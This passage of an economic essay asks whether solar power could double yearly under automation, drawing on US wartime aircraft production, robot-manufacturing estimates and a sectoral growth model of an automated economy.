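Weight is the better measure because the industry moved from small trainers towards heavy bombers. Output by weight more than doubled three years in a row and rose 45-fold in four years, a doubling time of under nine months. Growth slowed in 1944 partly because the military needed less. Monthly output peaked in March, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of official air force statistics. That year the government also cut aluminium production for fear of making too much.

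Solar has never had the kind of support that the US government gave aircraft manufacturing in World War II. The federal government financed 92 percent of the expansion in aircraft plants, so manufacturers took little risk. The workforce, including subcontractors, grew from about 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million at the end of 1943, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the air force's official history. Output per worker rose more than fourfold between early 1941 and mid-1944, as moving assembly lines replaced craftsmen who built each aircraft in one place.

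The bottleneck changed as the industry grew. Machine tools were scarce until the end of 1942. A plant in Omaha was supposed to be fully equipped by January 1942 but had only half its tools by then. A shortage of aluminium then held back production until the summer of 1943. After that, officials feared a general labour shortage, but it was much milder than they expected.

Managers and engineers were scarce throughout. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later, and few people knew how to run a company that large. In March 1943 the head of the Aircraft Production Board blamed delays mainly on bad management, while the air force blamed shortages of materials. If the board was right, AI that could plan and supervise production would have helped even without robots.

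Pressure to produce also made factories more efficient. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) used wartime records to study how aircraft plants responded to surging orders. Productivity rose mostly in the plants that were shortest of capacity, which improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. Solar manufacturers with half-idle factories have had good reason to cut costs, but little reason to find out how many panels a line could make under similar pressure.

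All this favours the view that solar's record is a floor. But the aircraft industry could grow so fast only because it was small. In 1939 its plants were worth $114 million, or 0.3 percent of the value of all American manufacturing plants. By the second quarter of 1944 the industry was using half of the country's aluminium. The value of aircraft plants grew 34-fold during the war, but the value of all manufacturing plants, including aircraft plants, grew by only 61 percent. That is about 11 percent a year, since nearly all the building took place over four and a half years.

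During the war, the government guaranteed purchases, provided finance and suspended peacetime rules, but total industrial capital would still have taken more than six years to double at that rate. The government was not trying to maximise industrial growth, and much of the output went to the front instead of into new factories. Even so, the aircraft figures are weak evidence that a whole economy could double every year.

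### Factories under ordinary management

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how quickly companies could make robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that the engineers and managers are still human, and mostly leave out robots that build more robots.

Production has grown faster after several sudden jumps in demand. American fighter production multiplied by 1.25 a year before the wartime build-up and by 2.8 a year during it, a ratio of 2.2. In the most comparable cases, this ratio was between 1.4 and 2.2. It was only about 1.2 for small military drones, whose yearly multiple rose from 1.11 to 1.32 with the war in Ukraine.

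Solar production has typically multiplied by about 1.3 a year. By the same method, a comparable shock would raise that to between 1.8 and 2.9, so production would double every 8 to 14 months. This is probably the best argument that solar could double every year without any robots, but it is optimistic, because most of the wartime industries started small and solar is already very large.

New factories would take months or years to add any output. Denain and Rivière find that a robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, though it can be done in 6 to 9. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months in the United States. Solar wafer and module plants have similar build times, while polysilicon plants have usually taken longer.

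Parts could also run short. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if every unit went to humanoids, world production of two of the main types would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year, though that is about 30 times the roughly 16,000 made in 2025. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

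Ten million robots that each worked three times as many hours as a person could do the work of 30 million people, slightly fewer than the 37 million needed to install 3 TW of solar in a year. Other industries would need robots too, so a shortage of robots, rather than of workers, could limit solar installation for the first few years.

### What automation would remove

The next table gives a judgement on each of the limits that could slow solar.

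| Limit | Would cheap robots and AI planning remove it? | Would waiving regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Willing buyers | Only if the new factories and robots use the power | No. Rules such as guaranteed prices created much of the demand |
| Finance | Partly, because new plants would earn more. Someone still has to save | Slightly |
| Permits and grid connections | Partly. AI could study connections and robots could build lines | Yes for permits, no for missing lines and transformers |
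| Factory construction | It would shorten the wait but not end it | Partly, mainly in Western countries |
| Labour | Yes, once there are enough robots | Slightly, by dropping licensing rules |
| Materials | Slowly. Opening mines takes years | Partly, by speeding up mine approvals |

Robots mainly relieve limits on labour, but since 2011 a lack of buyers has held solar back more often than a lack of workers. In today's solar industry, automation alone would therefore make panels cheaper and leave more factories idle. Growth would speed up a great deal only if automation also created new uses for electricity, as an industrial explosion would.

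Materials may be the hardest limit to overcome. Wartime aluminium went from severe shortage to feared surplus in about three years. This suggests polysilicon production could also grow quickly, since both materials come from plentiful minerals and need mainly factories and electricity. Silver and copper, however, depend on particular ore deposits. Robots could dig faster at existing mines, but no country has shown it can double its mine output every year.

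### Why the first doubling would be slow

Part 2 of Binder's series asks how long today's economy would take to reach its maximum growth rate once robots and AI could do all the work. It assumes that production methods stay the same. Binder starts with a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of existing output into a new, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes:

dK/dt = gK + sY

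K is the automated sector's capital, g its maximum growth rate, Y the output of the existing economy and s the share of that output invested in the new sector. If the automated sector starts from nothing,

K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose that each dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy, so K = kY, which happens after

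t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

The starting investment matters much less than the growth rate, because the new sector soon grows mainly from its own output. With g = 0.6 and k = 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years if investors put in 13 percent of output and 12.5 years if they put in only 0.1 percent. A 130-fold difference in investment therefore changes the time by less than a factor of three.

In the main calculation, Binder divides the American economy into 71 sectors and finds the fastest route to the mix of industries that grows quickest, without letting consumption fall below its present level. Machinery and metal production expand first, because the economy now makes too little of both for rapid growth, and their output doubles within months. Utilities, which supply the electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors to expand, because they are already large and adding capacity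 takes a lot of equipment.

The table shows how long utilities take to double if factories run around the clock.

| Average construction delay | Maximum share of output reinvested | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Half a year | 50% | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Half a year | 30% | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

Converting existing factories and buildings would save a few months at most. Much of the existing capital is housing, which is little use for making steel, and most of the rest produces things people need. This is a problem for the fast start in *AI 2027*, which depends on converting car factories. Such conversions could produce the first robots quickly but would do little to speed up growth in the energy supply.

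The true delay could be longer than Binder's central case of about four years, because the model starts with automation complete and investors ready to act, and both would take time. It could also be shorter, because companies might already have built many of the necessary machine and robot factories before automation was complete.

Installed solar capacity doubled to about 3 TW in the roughly 2.4 years to the end of 2025. In the central case, an automated economy would take longer, 4.3 years, to double its electricity supply for the first time. Its second doubling would take about as long as solar's latest one.

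The difference in size reverses this comparison. Solar's latest doubling added about 1.5 TW of panels, which produce roughly 0.2 TW on average. Doubling the world's electricity supply with solar alone would take 27 TW of new panels, 18 times as many.

If the whole world followed Binder's central path and solar supplied all the extra electricity, the world's solar fleet would have to grow from 3 to 30 TW in 4.3 years for the first doubling of the electricity supply. That is growth of about 70 percent a year, or a doubling about every 16 months. Panel production grew that fast from 2008 to 2011, but in 2011 the world made less than a twentieth of the panels it makes now. Doubling the electricity supply again would require the fleet to reach 84 TW in another 2.3 years, doubling about every 18 months.
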